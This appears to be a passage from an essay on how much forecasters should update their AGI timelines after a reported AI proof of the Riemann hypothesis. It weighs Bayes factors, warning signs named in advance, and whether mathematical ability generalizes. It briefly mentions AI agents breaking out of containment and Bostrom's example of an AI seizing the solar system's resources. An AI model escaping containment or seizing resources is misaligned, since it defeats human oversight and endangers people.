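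A sound forecast might not have needed to jump. In December 2024 Yudkowsky told readers to imagine how they would feel if an AI had just proved the Riemann hypothesis. Since they would predictably get that news one day, he argued, they should feel that way already. This is the martingale argument applied to a whole outlook on AI. Its weakness is that readers could predict an eventual proof but not its date, and a proof in 2026 is much stronger evidence of fast progress than a proof in 2050. Thezvi's version at the time allowed for this by advising readers to feel the shock immediately, undo a little of it whenever the expected date moved later, and keep some for the day the news arrived.

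Suppose a forecaster would give AGI by 2030 a 70% chance if AI proves Riemann by the end of 2026, and 30% if it doesn't. The size of the jump then depends on how likely they thought the proof was:

| Chance given to a proof by the end of 2026 | AGI forecast before the proof | After the proof | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 2.3 |
| 80% | 62% | 70% | 1.4 |

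Thezvi felt only what he calls a small lurch and mostly did not update, because he had already made most of the update after earlier results in mathematics. Someone who had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050 should update more, unless they think the proof has little to do with AGI. If their forecast for AGI would be 35% with a proof and 33% without one, it should barely move, however much the proof surprises them.

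### A warning sign named in advance

Yudkowsky thinks the proof is highly relevant to AGI. In his view, it was the one mathematical result that people had named over three decades as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. He compares the announcement to news that a private company has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons grade but comes from a process that could produce weapons-grade uranium.

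Thezvi adds that skeptics could dismiss earlier results by arguing that AI had solved whichever famous problems happened to suit it, but that nobody chose the Riemann hypothesis as a test after the fact. Some evidence for this comes from a 2024 remark by Andrew Sutherland, who was checking the proof two years later. In Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, he says he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems.

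The record is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky suggests. Häggström meant to cite a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as another example, but found that he had misremembered it and that Alexander had written about P versus NP. According to Aaronson, computer scientists used to say the sign would be AI solving any of the Millennium problems, alongside AI agents breaking out of containment. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* mentions the Riemann hypothesis, but in a story about an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to work on it. If people named half a dozen signs, at least one was more likely to appear than any particular one. Even so, the list was short, and AI has now done several of the things on it.

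Aaronson's essay appeared in September, after the Navier–Stokes result and before the Riemann result. He complains about people who once said they would worry when AI solved a Millennium problem, but who now insist that nobody ever doubted it could and name another feat that would change their minds. He proposes imagining the news sent back twenty years. If it would have looked like the start of a singularity then, he says, with "no backsies", it should count as one now.

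This is a good rule against moving the threshold, but it goes too far if it forbids learning anything from how AI passed the test. Suppose that in 2006 a skeptic thought AI had an 80% chance of solving a Millennium problem if it was close to general intelligence and a 1% chance if it wasn't. The Bayes factor for a solution would be 80. In 2026 the skeptic sees a system that solves the problem but can't remember last week's work, and decides that the 1% should have been 20%. The factor falls to 4, but even that should raise a 20% belief that AI is close to general intelligence to 50%. A skeptic whose belief doesn't change at all has to explain why a system far from general intelligence was just as likely to solve the problem as one close to it.

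Aaronson's position is compatible with such a discount. He thinks the singularity has started but is "wildly unevenly distributed". For example, he still unloads the dishwasher himself.

### Does the ability generalize?

Understanding AI takes Yudkowsky's reading seriously but says it could be totally wrong. The intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

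AI has an unusual advantage in mathematics because a system can try thousands of wrong arguments and keep the one that passes a definitive check in Lean. One of Sutherland's independent checkers took 28 minutes to go through the entire Riemann proof. No comparable check exists for a wedding or for most jobs. Hassabis still lists memory, consistency and learning from new experience among the problems to be solved before AGI.

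People also still supply much of the direction. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that human researchers set the agenda, provide the initial strategies and have to interpret the results. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, objects that mathematics is about asking why something is true, and that the Riemann proof does not answer that question.

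These are fair descriptions of AI in November 2026, but similar doubts have proved wrong before. Todd's 7% was based partly on an expected gap between problems with known answers and problems that need new ideas, and that gap closed within two years.

The two readings also differ less than they seem to. Yudkowsky's claim covers only fields with a definite test, so AI could be very bad at handling weddings and still confirm it. The key question is whether AI research is one of those fields, and Häggström thinks it has much in common with mathematics. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares responds to people who say the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than expected by pointing out that much more efficient AI algorithms may also turn out to be easier to find than expected.

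AI research is only partly like mathematics. A computer can measure whether a new training method is faster, but each experiment uses expensive chips and may take weeks, and a gain on a small model can vanish on a large one. It is also less clear than in mathematics which questions are worth asking. The AI agents that did all the engineering for two unpublished papers had trouble judging this, and their work did not satisfy the papers' authors. Inc. Russia similarly points out that AI cannot shorten real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

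### What would favour each reading

More theorems proved by AI would do little to settle the disagreement, because both sides now expect AI to keep solving mathematical problems. Even a resolution of P versus NP would barely favor one side over the other (a Bayes factor close to 1). The jump in the price of the P versus NP market is a forecast about mathematics and is weak evidence about AGI.

AI research would be a better test. If AI systems start to invent training methods as useful as Muon without human ideas, and the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index then rises above its prediction interval, the warning will look justified. The index was still on its trend in September, but Alpöge used an unreleased model, so public scores may lag behind what the laboratories already have. If several more generations of models produce many proofs while the top score stays on its trend and researchers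 still supply the ideas, the narrower reading will look more plausible.

Theoretical physics may show sooner whether AI's abilities extend beyond problems that can be marked automatically, because a proof checker can't decide whether a theory describes the world. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with GPT-6 Astra, proposed a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, and Nathaniel Craig used the same model to describe the Standard Model of particle physics on a lattice of points in space and time. Physicists are still debating the first, and Craig says the second needs more work before anyone can use it. If both turn out to be correct, AI's abilities extend somewhat beyond such problems. If physicists find them elegant but wrong, that would suggest AI depends heavily on having a checker.

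How much the human contributes also matters. VentureBeat describes a 16-year-old who has been solving conjectures in combinatorics with an AI system run from her laptop, which suggests that at least some problems no longer require an expert to guide the AI. A result on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis from someone with no training in the field would be much stronger evidence.

Hassabis has proposed a harder test, in which a system trained only on knowledge from before 1912 would try to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The system would have to work out which question to ask as well as how to answer it. Success would be very hard to explain as skill at checkable problems. Failure would be weaker evidence, because there may be too little text from before 1912 to train a strong model.
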